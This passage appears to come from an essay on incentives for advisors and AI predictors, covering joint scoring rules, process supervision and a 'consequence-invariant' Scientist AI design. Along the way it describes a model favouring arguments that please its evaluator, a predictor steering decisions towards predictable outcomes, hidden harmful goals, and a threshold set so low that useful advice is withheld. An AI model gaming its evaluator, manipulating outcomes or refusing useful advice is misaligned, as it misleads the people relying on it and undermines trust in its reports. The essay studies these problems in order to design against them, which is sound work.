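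A second advisor can make randomising unnecessary. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), the advisors' scores always add up to zero, and the client acts on the most favourable forecast it receives. Suppose two advisors agree that A has a 50% chance and B a 10% chance, and each is paid her rival's Brier penalty minus her own. If one says 5% for A, the other's honest 50% still leads the client to choose A, and the first advisor loses 0.20 on average. She also gains nothing by steering the client towards a predictable deal, because her rival would find it just as easy to predict. The payment depends on the size of the difference between their penalties, so it doesn't reward taking risks to finish first, as a prize for the best forecast would.

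Comparing advisors by their results can still lead to poor decisions if each cares only about winning. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) considers an observer who compares a decision-maker with a rival adviser over many rounds but sees only the results of the decision-maker's choices. If the two choose at the same time, a suitable average score can identify the better-informed one. But with two possible actions, no such score can also guarantee more than half the benefit of the best decisions, which choosing at random already achieves.

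None of these scores removes an advisor's outside reasons for preferring one decision, such as fear of a visible failure. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scores for experts who care which decision the client makes. Chen and colleagues explain that these scores compensate the expert for decisions she dislikes. The failure payment uses a similar idea, and both methods require the client to know roughly how much the advisor has at stake.

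### Judging the reasoning instead of the result

An evaluator who can see the advisor's evidence doesn't have to rely on a noisy outcome. If the officer could document why a deal had a 90% chance of success, the committee could approve of her recommendation even after the deal lost $20 million. Holmström's manager had no reason to avoid risk on average when he could show his superiors the odds. Lukyanov and colleagues also suggest that evaluators record whether a decision was defensible when the advisor made it, as a substitute for paying after failure. Developers can do something similar by rewarding the steps of a model's reasoning, often called process supervision.

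Judging advisors by their reasoning can bring conformity back, because the reward then depends partly on what the evaluator considers good reasoning. Suppose a model can support its advice with either a conventional argument that has a 50% chance of being sound or an unfamiliar one that has a 70% chance. Its evaluator rejects every unsound argument, but approves 90% of sound conventional arguments and only 60% of sound unfamiliar ones. The conventional argument would win approval 45% of the time and the unfamiliar one 42% of the time, so training would favour the argument that is less likely to be sound.

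Prat's traders face a similar problem, because their client can compare each action with what a talented trader would probably do. Written reasoning gives an evaluator even more to compare. Prendergast's workers would have an incentive to give the manager's preferred reasons as well as his preferred conclusion. These parallels are inferences, and the risk of such conformity should be smallest when the evaluator can check each step independently, as in arithmetic. For investment advice, an evaluator who has not yet seen the recommendation could check whether the model found the relevant evidence and considered its weaknesses. Part of the reward could still depend on the outcome, to offset the low ratings an evaluator might give to unfamiliar arguments that often prove right.

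### Training in which causing an outcome earns nothing

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing the effects of advice from training altogether. It describes a system called Scientist AI, whose central part only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its training is "consequence-invariant", meaning that it depends on a fixed set of data and initial assumptions and never rewards the system for what happens after someone uses one of its predictions. Developers also may not use those later results to choose between versions of the system.

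A predictor trained this way would gain nothing by steering the fund towards deal B, since training would not reward it for making an outcome easier to predict. It would also gain nothing by keeping a client or pleasing a user. Training a predictor on questions that are already resolved comes close to meeting this condition, because a forecast can't change a past outcome. A developer who later withdrew the version that customers complained about would violate the condition.

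The proposal also addresses the tendency to repeat popular opinion. Most text is recorded in the data as a claim someone made, with its source and date, rather than as a fact. If a thousand analysts wrote that a deal was good, the predictor would have to explain why they wrote it. They might have known about the deal, or they might have copied each other. The predictor might still follow the analysts, but only to the extent that it rated their claims as good evidence, which would be statistical herding.

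Bengio and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that this training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm through hidden goals, but they do not prove that its advice would be free of the milder distortions described here. They specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but do not give a finished method for it. The predictor could also be wrong because its data were poor, for example if cautious advisors had rarely tried an action.

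In the proposed design, software separate from the predictor decides what to recommend. It withholds an answer when the predictor estimates that giving it would increase the risk of harm by more than a set threshold. A company that feared blame for visible failures could still set the threshold so low that the system withheld useful advice.
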